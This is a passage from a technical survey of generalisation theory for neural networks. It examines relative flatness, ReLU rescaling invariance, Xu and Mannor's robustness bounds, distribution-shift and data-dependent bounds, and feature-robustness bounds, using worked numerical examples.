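If the loss is bounded and no training point lies exactly on a class boundary, some C always satisfies this relaxed condition, so the condition's strength depends on how large C has to be. Suppose one training point in a hundred has a boundary at a relative distance of 0.1, and using the wrong label there changes the loss by 1. The average error just across the boundary is 0.01, so C must be about 10. At δ = 0.1, the remainder, which is meant to be negligible, could then be 0.01, which is not small next to a main term of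 0.025.

### When labels change nearby

Petzka and colleagues also drop the assumption for the case where the features are the inputs themselves and the correct label is a smooth function y(x). A perturbation then changes the loss through both the prediction and the label. The label contributes a first-order term, which training does not make zero because it changes only the weights, not y(x). For a single matrix A, this term can outweigh the curvature term when δ is small.

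Averaging over orthogonal matrices cancels the first-order term, but several second-order terms remain besides the one that κ measures. One comes from the curvature of the loss in the label, another from the interaction between label and prediction, and a third from the curvature of y(x). All are of order δ², like the term in κ.

If the correct label in the two-point example is 2x₁ + x₂ everywhere, the prediction term and the label term are 0.025 each, the interaction is −0.05, and y(x) has no curvature. The terms add up to 0, as found earlier, but κ is still 10.

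κ can also underestimate how much the loss rises. Suppose both training points have label 0, the correct label elsewhere is x₁x₂, and the model predicts 0 for every input. The model fits its training data and has κ = 0, the smallest value possible at a minimum. Yet a random step of length 0.1 from either point raises the loss by about 0.005 on average. This increase can't be calculated from the training loss alone, because it depends on labels that are not in the training set.

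Classification is a more favorable case. If y(x) gives class probabilities that are exactly 0 or 1 at a training point, their slope there must be zero, because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1. The only label term left is the one from the curvature of y(x). Petzka and colleagues take the frequent correlation between flatness and generalisation as a sign that real data mostly satisfy the assumption. In a synthetic experiment they ran, the correlation disappeared when labels were not locally constant. The inference from real data is indirect, however, because flatness could correlate with generalisation for other reasons.

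### Rescaling a ReLU network

For any positive number λ, max(0, λz) = λ · max(0, z), so multiplying all the weights of one ReLU layer by λ and dividing those of the next layer by λ doesn't change what the network computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows how this rescaling changes the Hessian. It divides the second derivatives within the first layer by λ², multiplies those within the second layer by λ², and leaves the mixed ones unchanged.

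Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent minimum that is as sharp as one likes. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region doesn't help. Dinh and colleagues show that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is all zeros, so this measure rates all such minima as equally flat.

The earlier example of the network v · max(0, ux) shows why κ is unaffected:

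| | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 0.1, v = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivative in u | 2 | 200 |
| Second derivative in v | 2 | 0.02 |
| Trace of the full Hessian | 4 | 200.02 |
| κ for the first layer, u² times its second derivative | 2 | 2 |
| κ for the second layer, v² times its second derivative | 2 | 2 |

The general proof works in the same way. If each row s of the layer is multiplied by λ_s and other layers compensate, ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is multiplied by λ_s λ_t and tr(H_{s,t}) is divided by the same factor, so each term of κ is unchanged. This covers rescaling whole layers and most individual neurons.

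The exception is rescaling individual neurons in the feature layer, which multiplies some columns of w but not others. In the earlier variant of the two-point example, where an extra layer doubled the second feature, κ rises from 10 to 21.25 although the model computes the same function. Petzka and colleagues handle this by first rescaling each feature by its spread over the training set. They specify the variance, but only the standard deviation makes the result invariant, because doubling a feature quadruples its variance. With the standard deviation, both versions of the example give κ = 10.

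Dinh and colleagues also argue that sensitivity to the input is no better than flatness for judging generalisation, because it depends on how one represents the input, for instance on preprocessing. κ likewise depends on how the network represents its features. Standardising the features sets their scales by convention, but κ can still change if an invertible matrix mixes the features and its inverse is absorbed into w.

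Other proposals address the rescaling problem differently. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) shows that a linear change of coordinates can set the trace of the Hessian to any chosen value without changing the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, and builds its measure on those relative sizes. But rescaling two layers by different factors can change the relative sizes too. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses a measure that is invariant in theory. In its experiment, rescaling layers greatly raised the ordinary Hessian sharpness. Because one component of the new measure had to be estimated from data, that measure also rose, though much less.

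### Linear regression and the ridge penalty

For a linear model that predicts wx, with squared error and the inputs as features, the Hessian doesn't depend on w, and κ becomes

κ = 2 · (average of ‖xᵢ‖² over the training set) · ‖w‖²

This is a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty that ridge regression adds to the loss to keep the weights small. Petzka and colleagues write the constant as a sum over the training examples, but since their empirical risk is an average, the constant must be an average too. In the two-point example, the average of ‖xᵢ‖² is 1, which gives 2 · 5 = 10 as before, whereas the sum would give 20.

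Because the loss is quadratic, the average loss under random perturbations of relative size δ, with labels held fixed, is exactly R(w) + δ²κ/(2m). Minimising this average is therefore ridge regression. In the two-point example with δ = 0.1, the added term is 0.005 · ‖w‖², and the best weights shrink from (2, 1) to about (1.98, 0.99). Petzka and colleagues relate feature robustness to the older practice of adding noise to a layer during training.

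Two cautions from the general theory also apply to ridge regression. First, its results depend on the units of each input, so practitioners usually standardise the inputs beforehand, much as Petzka and colleagues standardise features. Second, Petzka and colleagues consider the assumption of locally constant labels least realistic for regression. If the true relationship is linear, the labels change with the inputs, and shrinking the weights of a model that is already correct makes it worse. Ridge regression can still help when labels are noisy or data are scarce, but the argument from locally constant labels doesn't explain why.

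### What one average leaves out

κ is one weighted average of the curvature of one layer, and models with the same κ can differ in how they respond to the worst perturbation. Dropping the second point from the two-point example leaves κ at 10, although it doubles the largest change for a matrix of norm 1 from 0.025 to 0.05.

Petzka and colleagues define a second measure for this purpose, maximal relative flatness, which is the sum over the rows of ‖w_s‖² times the largest eigenvalue of H_{s,s}. For a layer with d rows, δ²d/2 times this measure bounds the change for every matrix of norm at most 1, up to terms of order δ³. The bound is exactly 0.025 with both points and 0.05 with one. They prefer the trace for their main result because, as the 2020 paper explains, the Hessian of a trained network tends to have a few very large eigenvalues and many small ones, so a measure based on the largest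 reflects only the outliers.

One can also infer little about earlier layers from a small κ at one layer. Suppose a network computes v · max(0, 100x − 99) with v = 1 and fits the point x = 1, y = 1. If we cut the network just before v, the feature value is 1 and κ = 2, so raising the feature by 1% raises the loss by only 0.0001. If we cut it before the first layer, κ = 20,000, and raising the input by 1% doubles the prediction and raises the loss by 1. Petzka and colleagues suggest calculating κ for every layer and adding up the values, but Theorem 5 applies to each layer separately.

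Finally, κ omits terms above second order. For example, a model with one feature might predict max(0, wφ − 1.02), with w = 1, φ = 1 and label 0. The prediction is 0 and stays 0 under small changes of the weight, so κ = 0. Raising the feature by 10% switches the unit on, and the loss rises to 0.0064. The estimate of zero is exact for perturbations below 2%, but that limit can't be determined from κ.

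## Generalisation bounds from loss robustness

Loss robustness limits how much the loss varies around the training examples, and a short argument turns that limit into a generalisation bound. Suppose an algorithm is (K, ε(S))-robust, the loss lies between 0 and M, and the n training examples are independent draws from the data distribution. Xu and Mannor prove that, with probability at least 1 − η,

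|R(f_S) − R(f_S, S)| ≤ ε(S) + M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/η)) / n)

The square root, multiplied by M, is the concentration term, which covers the chance difference between the share of training examples that land in each cell and the cell's true probability. The other term, ε(S), covers differences in loss within cells. Calculating ε(S) exactly would require checking every point in every cell that contains a training example, so Zou and colleagues bound it using the sharpness of the minimum.

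### The proof

Let pᵢ be the probability that a new example falls in cell Cᵢ, nᵢ the number of training examples in that cell, and Lᵢ the expected loss of f_S on a new example from that cell. Splitting the expected risk by cell gives R(f_S) = Σ pᵢLᵢ. Now add and subtract the same sum with the observed share nᵢ/n in place of pᵢ:

R(f_S) − R(f_S, S) = [ Σ (nᵢ/n)Lᵢ − R(f_S, S) ] + Σ (pᵢ − nᵢ/n)Lᵢ

The square brackets compare the loss of each training example with Lᵢ, the average loss over points in the same cell. Robustness keeps the loss at each of those points within ε(S) of the training example's loss, so the brackets contribute at most ε(S). Cells without training examples have nᵢ = 0 and drop out, so the definition doesn't need to constrain them.

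In the remaining sum, each Lᵢ lies between 0 and M, so the sum is at most M · Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n|. To control this, consider all the sets one can form by joining cells together. With K cells there are 2^K such unions, and Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n| is exactly twice the largest amount by which any union's share of the sample exceeds its probability. For one fixed union, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an excess of λ/2 or more to exp(−nλ²/2). Adding up over all the unions gives

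Pr[ Σ |pᵢ − nᵢ/n| ≥ λ ] ≤ 2^K · exp(−nλ²/2)

which Xu and Mannor cite as the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality. Setting the right side equal to η and solving for λ gives the square root in the theorem. The K ln 2 under the root is the logarithm of the number of unions.

The proof gives a slightly looser bound than necessary. The differences pᵢ − nᵢ/n add up to zero and the Lᵢ are never negative, so the last sum is at most M/2 times the sum of absolute differences. This halves the concentration term without any new assumption. The figures below use the theorem as Xu and Mannor state it.

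### Why the cells have to come first

The bound holds for any learned model, however it depends on the sample. pᵢ and nᵢ depend only on the data and the cells, which are fixed before the data are seen. Training affects the Lᵢ, but the proof uses only the fact that they lie between 0 and M. The bound therefore has no term for the complexity of the model class.

The bound can fail if the cells are chosen after seeing the training data. Suppose a lookup table memorises 50,000 training examples, with loss 0 on each of them and loss 1 everywhere else. Suppose also that the inputs are continuous, so no training example recurs. If one cell holds the training examples and another holds everything else, then K = 2 and ε(S) = 0, and the formula gives a gap of at most 0.013 for η = 0.05, although the true gap is 1. The proof fails because the first cell contains the whole sample but has probability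 zero. When the cells are fixed in advance, the training examples share their cells with other points, so ε(S) is 1 and the bound holds.

Xu and Mannor can partly answer Petzka and colleagues' objection to choosing the cells in advance. A classifier's margin, for instance, determines how small the cells must be but is known only after training. Xu and Mannor therefore prove a version of their bound for a list of partitions, one for each K, drawn up in advance. One can then pick the K with the lowest bound after training. This version replaces ln(1/η) with ln(K(K + 1)/η), which works because the failure probabilities η/(K(K + 1)) add up to η. At n = 50,000 and K = 1,000, the change raises the concentration term only from 0.167 to 0.169.

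So the size of the cells can depend on the training data without weakening the bound much, but their positions cannot. Xu and Mannor list partitions that adapt fully to the sample as an open problem, and say that their proof does not extend straightforwardly to these. One use they mention for such a result is nearest-neighbour methods, whose natural cells surround the training points.

### How K grows with dimension

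With M = 1, n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the concentration term is about 0.17 for K = 1,000 and about 5.3 for K = 1,000,000. The gap between two averages of numbers from 0 to 1 can't exceed 1, so the bound for a million cells gives no information. The term is below 1 only when K is less than about 36,000, or roughly 0.72 cells per training example.

A grid can easily exceed such numbers of cells, because dividing each of q coordinates into b intervals gives b^q cells. For the earlier network with 784 inputs, cutting every input range in half gives 2^784 cells, or about 10^236. With at most 36,000 cells, one can halve the ranges of only 15 inputs, or 11 if the cells also have to separate ten classes.

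Larger cells reduce K but increase ε(S). To see the trade, suppose the examples are points in a q-dimensional unit cube, and moving a point changes its loss by at most the largest change in any one coordinate. With b intervals per coordinate, ε(S) is at most 1/b. Because this limit does not depend on the sample, one can work out the best b in advance and pay nothing for the choice. For n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the best grids with at least two intervals per coordinate are:

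| Dimension q | Intervals b | Cells K | ε(S) | Concentration term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 54 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| 2 | 14 | 196 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.416 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.500 | 0.169 | 0.669 |
| 14 | 2 | 16,384 | 0.500 | 0.674 | 1.174 |

In 14 or more dimensions, no grid of this kind gives a bound below 1. With n examples in q dimensions, the best achievable bound shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/(q+2)), so in ten dimensions, halving it eventually takes about 4,000 times as many examples.

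Assuming a loss this smooth is also optimistic for a neural network. Xu and Mannor consider a network of L layers with absolute error as the loss. If the activation function never has a slope above 1, as with ReLU, and the absolute values of the weights into any neuron add up to at most a, their proof gives ε(S) = (1 + a^L)γ for cells of width γ. (The stated result omits the 1.) With a = 2 and ten layers, ε(S) is 1,025γ, so keeping it at 0.1 requires about 10,000 intervals per coordinate. Even with two inputs and one label, this gives about 10^12 cells.

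They point out that the number of hidden units does not appear in this result. Zou and colleagues likewise stress that K does not depend on the size of the model, so the bound remains usable for networks with more weights than training examples. Both statements are correct, but size can still affect the bound through ε(S). Widening a layer adds terms to the sums that *a* bounds, so *a* grows unless the weights shrink to compensate.

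Real data usually fill only a small part of the input space, so covering fewer dimensions may be enough. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) tries this for grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. It projects the network's internal representation onto a subspace and builds the cells there. The number of dimensions is the stable rank of the trained linear map (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value) divided by the square of a tolerance for projection error. As training lowers the stable rank, the exponent in the covering term falls. For a stable rank of 3, tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the number of dimensions from 12 to 300.

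In this approach, the trained map determines the number of dimensions, so the cells depend on the training data. Xu and Mannor's theorem does not cover such cells without a further argument that accounts for this dependence. The same problem arises whenever one draws cells in a learned feature space.

### Quantiles and dependent data

The argument about cell frequencies also bounds quantities other than the average loss. For n = 50,000, K = 1,000 and η = 0.05, the sample shares differ from the cell probabilities by at most 0.167 in total. Xu and Mannor use this to show that the median loss on new data is at most the 67th percentile of the training losses plus ε(S). This result does not depend on the loss ceiling M, which is convenient for cross-entropy because it has no upper limit.

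They also cover training data from a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before, as with successive positions of a robot. If the influence of the starting point fades fast enough, the bound keeps its form, except that the square root becomes a fourth root. With the numbers above, the concentration term is then at least 0.58, even when the examples are independent. The original theorem gives 0.17 for independent examples, so much of the increase comes from the method of proof rather than the dependence.

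### Is robustness necessary?

Xu and Mannor's weak robustness drops the cells. It requires a collection Dₙ of possible fresh samples for each sample size n. The probability that a fresh sample of size n falls in Dₙ must tend to 1, and the highest average loss on any sample in Dₙ must exceed the average training loss by an amount that tends to zero or less. They prove that weak robustness is equivalent to generalisation, where an algorithm generalises if its generalisation gap has no positive limit as n grows.

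One direction follows from adding two terms. Suppose M = 1, a fresh sample falls in Dₙ with probability 0.99, and average losses within Dₙ exceed the training loss by at most 0.02. The expected risk then exceeds the training loss by at most 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, and both terms shrink as n grows.

For the other direction, suppose an algorithm is not weakly robust. Then, for infinitely many n, the average loss on a fresh sample exceeds the training loss by some fixed amount, say 0.1, with at least some fixed probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over a large fresh sample is almost certainly close to the expected risk. The expected risk therefore exceeds the training loss by at least 0.05 for infinitely many n, so the algorithm does not generalise.

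Xu and Mannor conclude that robustness is a fundamental property required for a learning algorithm to work. The theorem supports this only for weak robustness, whose definition does not refer to nearby points and is close to a restatement of generalisation. The average loss on a large fresh sample is nearly the expected risk, so requiring that loss not to exceed the training loss is nearly the same as requiring the algorithm to generalise.

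Loss robustness with cells is not necessary for generalisation. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is +1 above 0.505 and −1 below it. The loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A learner places its threshold midway between the highest input with label −1 and the lowest with label +1. With 50,000 examples, its average error on new data is about 0.00001.

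Dividing the inputs into 100 equal intervals and splitting each by label gives K = 200. The learned threshold lies inside the interval from 0.50 to 0.51. Any training example in that interval shares its cell with points of the same label on the other side of the threshold, and the classifier gets those points wrong. So ε(S) = 1, and the bound exceeds 1 however large n is. A finer grid doesn't help unless one of its edges falls between the learned threshold and the nearest training examples.

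Pseudo-robustness makes the bound informative in this case by exempting some training examples from the condition. About 1% of the examples lie in the bad interval, and they add 0.01 to the bound. With a concentration term of 0.075, the total is 0.085, which is still thousands of times the true gap.

### Data from a shifted distribution

Xu and Mannor conjectured that a similar bound would hold when the new data follow a slightly different distribution, with an extra term for the size of the difference. Zou and colleagues prove such a bound. Let T be a sample of n examples from the new distribution, and let nᵢ(S) and nᵢ(T) be the numbers of examples from the two samples in cell Cᵢ. With probability at least 1 − η, the expected risk on the new distribution is at most

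R(f_S, S) + M · d(S, T) + 2ε(S) + 3M · √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/η)) / n)

where d(S, T) = Σ |nᵢ(S) − nᵢ(T)| / n. A shift that moves examples only within their cells leaves d(S, T) unchanged, so a robust model pays nothing extra for it. Older bounds on distribution shift often use a distance that depends on the whole class of models and grows with it.

The factors 2 and 3 arise because Zou and colleagues combine the generalisation gap on the original distribution with the difference in risk between the two distributions. Comparing the loss on S directly with the risk on the new distribution gives smaller constants. The proof follows that of the original theorem, with the cell probabilities of the new distribution in place of pᵢ. Robustness covers every point in an occupied cell, whichever distribution it comes from, so the differences within cells contribute ε(S) only once. The new cell probabilities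 differ from the shares in S by at most d(S, T) plus one ordinary sampling error for T. The resulting bound is ε(S) + M · d(S, T) plus the concentration term from Xu and Mannor's theorem, with a factor of 1.

Zou and colleagues compare their bound with an earlier one by Zhao and others in a synthetic experiment. Each data point has 100 core features, which depend on the label, and 100 spurious features, which depend on an attribute that agrees with the label in 90% of the training data and half of the test data. The core features are much noisier than the spurious ones, so a model is likely to rely on the attribute. They train logistic regression models of increasing size on n = 500 points and set K = 1,000.

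For η = 0.05 and a loss of at most 1, the last term of their theorem is then about 5. The direct argument reduces it to 1.67, which still exceeds the largest possible loss. Having more cells than examples also inflates d(S, T). If the 1,000 cells were equally likely, two samples of 500 points each from the same distribution would have an average d(S, T) of about 1.35, out of a maximum of 2.

One row of the figure plots the test error, the concentration terms and the complete bounds against model size. The curve for the earlier bound rises because one of its terms grows with the complexity of the model class, while the curve for the new bound stays flat. But Zou and colleagues use K = 1,000 for every model size, so their concentration term is flat because of the formula, not because of anything found in the experiment. They describe this term as order √K and give the earlier one only up to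 a constant, so the heights of such curves depend on which constants one includes.

The other row varies how often the attribute agrees with the label in training. Both the distance and the bound change with the shift, and Zou and colleagues report that their bounds are tighter than the earlier ones. They plot the test error on the worst of four groups, one for each combination of label and attribute, but their theorem bounds the average loss on the new data, which can be lower than the loss on the worst group.

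The experiment illustrates an advantage in how the bound scales, since a bound that does not depend on model size must be tighter than one that grows with it once models are large enough. But the bound gives no useful guarantee for any of the trained models, because its concentration term alone is larger than any error they could make. At K = 1,000, even the original theorem for unshifted data needs about 1,400 examples before its concentration term falls below 1.

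### Counting only occupied cells

*Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, by Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues, addresses the factor √K. In 2017 Agrawal and Jia claimed an improved inequality for cell frequencies, but Qian and others refuted it and proved that a lower bound for the least favourable distribution also grows as √K. This suggests that the factor can't be removed for every distribution, but one can sometimes tell from the training sample that the actual distribution is more favourable.

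The new bound uses the number of cells that contain at least one training example, which we can write as O. The gap is at most

ε(S) + ζ · [ (√2 + 1) · √(O · ln(2K/η) / n) + 2 · O · ln(2K/η) / n ]

with probability at least 1 − η. Here ζ is the largest loss of the trained model on any possible example. It replaces M, which has to cover every model the algorithm might produce. The improvement can matter for cross-entropy, although ζ still includes examples with wrong labels. A classifier that gives one of them a probability of one in a million has a ζ of at least 13.8.

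The proof bounds each cell's deviation separately. With high probability, no cell's share of the sample falls short of its probability pᵢ by more than √(2pᵢ · ln(K/η) / n). This requires a union bound over K events instead of 2^K, so the result depends on K only through its logarithm. Shares and probabilities both sum to 1, so the total probability of the empty cells equals the net amount by which the occupied cells' shares exceed their probabilities. One can therefore express the whole error in terms of the O occupied cells, even if a great many cells are empty.

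For n = 50,000, η = 0.05 and M = ζ = 1, the two concentration terms compare as follows:

| Cells K | Occupied cells O | Xu and Mannor | Data-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.27 | 2.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 5.27 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 5.27 | 0.15 |

The new bound is much better when almost all cells are empty, but much worse when most are occupied, because of its larger constants and the logarithm. With a million cells, the new bound is below 1 only if the training data occupy no more than about 300 of them, or one cell for every 165 examples.

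The paper argues that such concentration is common. It proves that if the cell probabilities, sorted from largest to smallest, decay exponentially, then O grows only like a power of ln n and does not depend on K. For example, if the k-th largest probability is at most e^(−k/10), then O is at most about 128 for n = 50,000, and the concentration term is about 0.6 with a million cells. The paper also reports that O was far smaller than K on various real data sets.

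The bound is still uninformative for very fine grids. Halving the range of each of 784 inputs gives 2^784 cells, so ln K is 543, and the bound is below 1 only if all 50,000 training examples fall into at most nine cells. If cells also separate labels, a data set with ten classes occupies at least ten. In their experiment, Zou and colleagues follow the 2022 paper's method of projecting the inputs onto random directions and dividing the projected space into cells. This keeps K manageable, but two inputs with similar projections can be far apart in the original space, so ε(S) may be large.

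A stronger version of the theorem replaces ζ with the expected loss within each cell. If the data are split equally among 100 of a million cells, and the expected loss in each of those cells is 0.05, the concentration term falls from 0.52 to 0.27. It doesn't fall further because the training data contain no information about the loss in empty cells, where the expected loss could be 1.

### Local robustness terms

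All of these refinements leave ε(S) as a worst case over the whole training set. In the threshold example, a single bad interval makes ε(S) equal to 1, so the bound is uninformative however small the concentration term is.

Xu and Mannor's proof also gives a bound that uses an average over cells instead of the worst case. Let εᵢ be the largest difference in loss between a training example in cell Cᵢ and any other point in that cell. The expression in square brackets in the proof is at most Σ (nᵢ/n)εᵢ, the average of the εᵢ weighted by the number of training examples in each cell. The proof replaces every εᵢ by the largest one only at the end, to simplify the bound. In the threshold example, the average is 0.01, while the largest εᵢ is 1. Pseudo-robustness also gives 0.01 there, but it counts the full M for each example that fails the condition, whereas the average counts only the actual difference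 εᵢ.

The advantage is clearer when classes overlap. Suppose inputs are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, but an input x has label +1 only with probability x. The best possible classifier predicts +1 above 0.5 and has an error of 0.25. If we divide the inputs into 101 intervals and split them by label, the middle interval contains the threshold. A training example eventually falls into that interval, after which ε(S) is 1, and the bound on the error approaches 1.25 as n grows. With the weighted average, the bound approaches 0.26. If the intervals also become narrower as n grows, slowly enough that K/n still tends to zero, the weighted-average bound approaches the true value of 0.25.

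Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026) make the same point about deep networks in *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*. They argue that the robustness term is much of the reason bounds are uninformative, particularly when the loss can only be 0 or 1, although researchers have mostly blamed the concentration term. A rough calculation supports them. With 10,000 cells and the standard ImageNet collection's 1.28 million or so training images, Xu and Mannor's concentration term is only about 0.10. But with so few cells for such complex images, the network's predictions very likely change within at least one occupied cell. One change on a labelled example is enough to make ε(S) equal to 1.

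Their bound scales each region's robustness term by the numbers of stable and unstable samples in that region, so a region where the model is unreliable no longer determines the result for all the others. They report that, for a range of robust networks trained on ImageNet, the bound was always informative, came close to the measured performance and was the tightest among existing methods. These results are much better than a worst-case ε(S) could give on a problem of this size, but the networks were selected for robustness and would be expected to have few unstable samples.

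The strength of the guarantee from any such count depends on how one establishes that a sample is stable. Xu and Mannor's definition covers every point in the cell, so testing a finite number of perturbed images can prove that a sample is unstable but not that the loss stays the same across the entire cell. A bound holds with the stated probability only if one proves stability for the whole cell or adds a term for the untested points.

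## Generalisation bounds from feature robustness

Feature robustness concerns the loss in small clouds around the training examples. Bounding the loss on new data also requires knowing how well those clouds represent the data distribution, which Petzka and colleagues call representativeness. They prove that the generalisation gap equals the sum of a representativeness term and a feature robustness term. One can estimate feature robustness from the training set if labels are locally constant, but representativeness is harder to bound because it depends on the unknown data distribution. In the worst case, the representativeness term shrinks very slowly as the training set grows.

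### The decomposition

Divide the input space into n regions, each containing exactly one training example. The expected risk is the sum over regions of the region's probability times the average loss there. This is exact, but nobody knows the probabilities or how the data are distributed within a region. Petzka and colleagues therefore replace each probability by 1/n, and the distribution in region i by a cloud of their own choosing around the training example xᵢ. Representativeness is the error this causes:

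Rep = R(f) − (1/n) · Σ (average loss in the cloud around xᵢ)

The same definition works in feature space, with clouds around the feature vectors φ(xᵢ). There they use the round clouds that come from random rotations of random size, so the average change in loss within the clouds is the averaged feature robustness from before:

F = (1/n) · Σ (average loss in the cloud around φ(xᵢ) − loss at φ(xᵢ))

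Adding the two gives

R(f) − R(f, S) = Rep + F

The average loss in the clouds appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels, so the equation is an identity. It holds for any model, sample and clouds, without a failure probability.

For example, suppose there is one feature, spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the correct label is always 0. The model predicts z − 1 for a feature value z, the loss is squared error, and the only training example has z = 1. The training loss is 0 and the expected risk is 1/12, or about 0.0833. If the cloud is spread evenly within a distance δ of the training example, the terms are:

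| δ | F | Rep | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0 | 0.0833 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | −0.1042 | 0.0833 |

If the cloud has size zero, the generalisation gap consists entirely of representativeness, and the decomposition does not help explain it. At δ = 0.5 the cloud matches the data distribution exactly and feature robustness accounts for the whole gap, but finding such a cloud requires knowing the distribution.

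A small F alone therefore does not guarantee a small generalisation gap. Suppose a model has loss 0 within a tiny distance of every training example and loss 1 everywhere else. For small enough clouds F is 0, and the generalisation gap of nearly 1 comes entirely from the representativeness term. That term depends on the model as well as on the data.

Xu and Mannor's proof has the same structure. If the cloud around each training example is the data distribution restricted to that example's cell, representativeness becomes the sum of (pᵢ − nᵢ/n)Lᵢ over the cells, which they bound by comparing cell frequencies with cell probabilities. Their clouds match the data within each cell, but the shape of the clouds is unknown, so the robustness term has to cover the worst point in the cell. Petzka and colleagues choose their clouds, so they can average over them and get a curvature. However, their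 round clouds only roughly match the data, which adds a second source of error.

### Representativeness as density estimation

Averaging the n clouds gives a function p̂ on feature space, which is high where there are many training examples and low where there are few. Statisticians call p̂ a kernel density estimate, because it approximates the density p from which the feature vectors come. If L(z) is the model's loss at the feature vector z, then

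Rep = ∫ (p(z) − p̂(z)) · L(z) dz

Since the loss lies between 0 and M, a good density estimate makes representativeness small. Petzka and colleagues split its error into two parts.

Blurring error is the error that would remain with unlimited data. It arises because replacing each point by a cloud spreads out the density. A round cloud spreads mass equally in opposite directions, so the first-order effects cancel, and if p is smooth, this error is proportional to δ².

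Sampling noise comes from having only n examples. A cloud with relative radius δ covers a volume proportional to δᵐ, so the number of examples that contribute to p̂ at any one place is roughly proportional to nδᵐ. In high dimensions this number is tiny unless the clouds are wide. Petzka and colleagues bound the noise with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean. With probability at least 1 − η, the two parts together give

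|Rep| ≤ a · δ² + b / √(η · n · δᵐ)

up to terms that shrink faster. The constants a and b depend on M, the feature distribution and the shape of the clouds.

Wider clouds increase the blurring and reduce the noise. The two shrink at the same rate if δ = n^(−1/(4+m)), and both are then proportional to n^(−2/(4+m)). With this δ, the curvature formula bounds F by n^(−2/(4+m)) · κ/(2m). Adding everything up gives their Theorem 6. With probability at least 1 − η,

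R(f) − R(f, S) ≲ n^(−2/(4+m)) · (κ/(2m) + C₁ + C₂/√η)

where C₁ comes from the blurring and C₂ from the noise. The sign ≲ means that the inequality leaves out terms that shrink faster as n grows.

### How the bound depends on dimension

For n = 50,000, the factor in front of the brackets is close to 1 for all but the narrowest layers:

| Features m | n^(−2/(4+m)) | Cloud size δ | Data needed to halve the factor |
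|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 8 times as much |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 128 times as much |
| 84 | 0.78 | 0.88 | about 2 · 10¹³ times as much |
| 512 | 0.96 | 0.98 | about 5 · 10⁷⁷ times as much |

The last hidden layer of LeNet-5, a small image classifier that Petzka and colleagues use in their experiments, usually has 84 neurons. A width of 512 is common in larger image networks.

At the same dimension, this rate is still better than the one for loss robustness with a grid. In ten dimensions, halving the grid bound takes about 4,000 times as many examples, compared with 128 times as many for feature robustness. The sampling noise has the same form in both bounds, since a grid of cells with width δ has about δ⁻ᵐ cells. But the grid bound's other term, the worst change in loss within a cell, is proportional to δ, while the blurring error in feature robustness is proportional to δ² because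 it averages over round clouds and assumes a smooth density.

The constants can still make the bound uninformative. Suppose m = 10, M = 1, and the feature vectors fill a shell evenly, with lengths from 1 to 2 and slightly smoothed edges. Then C₂ is at least about 2.6, whatever the shape of the clouds. For n = 50,000 and η = 0.05, the term with C₂ alone contributes about 2.5, although the gap can't exceed 1. That term falls below 1 only with more than about 31 million examples. The curvature term would match it only if κ were about 235, so for flatter models the bound depends more on the data than on flatness.

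The cloud sizes in the table are also a problem because the derivation leaves out terms of order δ³. This is reasonable if δ is small, but at m = 84, δ² is 0.78 and δ³ is 0.69. Reducing δ to 0.1 takes 10^(4+m) examples, which is 10¹⁴ for ten features. The formal version of the theorem requires a sufficiently large sample, but for wide layers no real sample is large enough. One could instead concentrate the clouds near their centres, but making them ten times narrower multiplies C₂ by 10^(m/2).

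Clouds this wide also conflict with the assumption that labels are locally constant. ReLU features are never negative, so any two feature vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, and if they have the same length, balls with a relative radius of 0.88 around them overlap. When the two examples belong to different classes, a point in the overlap would need two labels. The relaxed condition on labels doesn't help, because at this δ its error of up to Cδ³ can be as large as the terms the theorem keeps.

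### Features learned from the same sample

The proof of Theorem 6 averages over training sets while keeping the network fixed, but a trained network depends on its training set. If it didn't, the theorem would be weaker than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality would bound the generalisation gap by about 0.005 for n = 50,000, M = 1 and η = 0.05, in any dimension.

A small change to the proof solves the problem for the head. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the noise in Rep is at most the square root of ∫(p̂ − p̄)² dz times the square root of ∫L² dz, where p̄ is the average of p̂ over training sets. The first integral doesn't involve the head, so bounding it once covers every head, including one trained on the same sample. The constants are the same as in the original proof. The dependence on m therefore comes from covering all heads at once.

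No similar change works for the feature extractor. A density estimate is reliable only if the feature vectors φ(xᵢ) are independent draws from the density p, and they are not if φ was trained on the same inputs xᵢ.

The theorem can then fail. For example, suppose a single feature lies between 2.5 and 3.5 for inputs with label +1, and between −3.5 and −2.5 for inputs with label −1. A very flexible φ can move the feature value of each training input 2 closer to zero and leave other inputs unchanged. The head predicts the sign of the feature if its absolute value is below 2, and the opposite sign otherwise. With loss 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one, the training loss is 0 and nearly every new input has loss 1.

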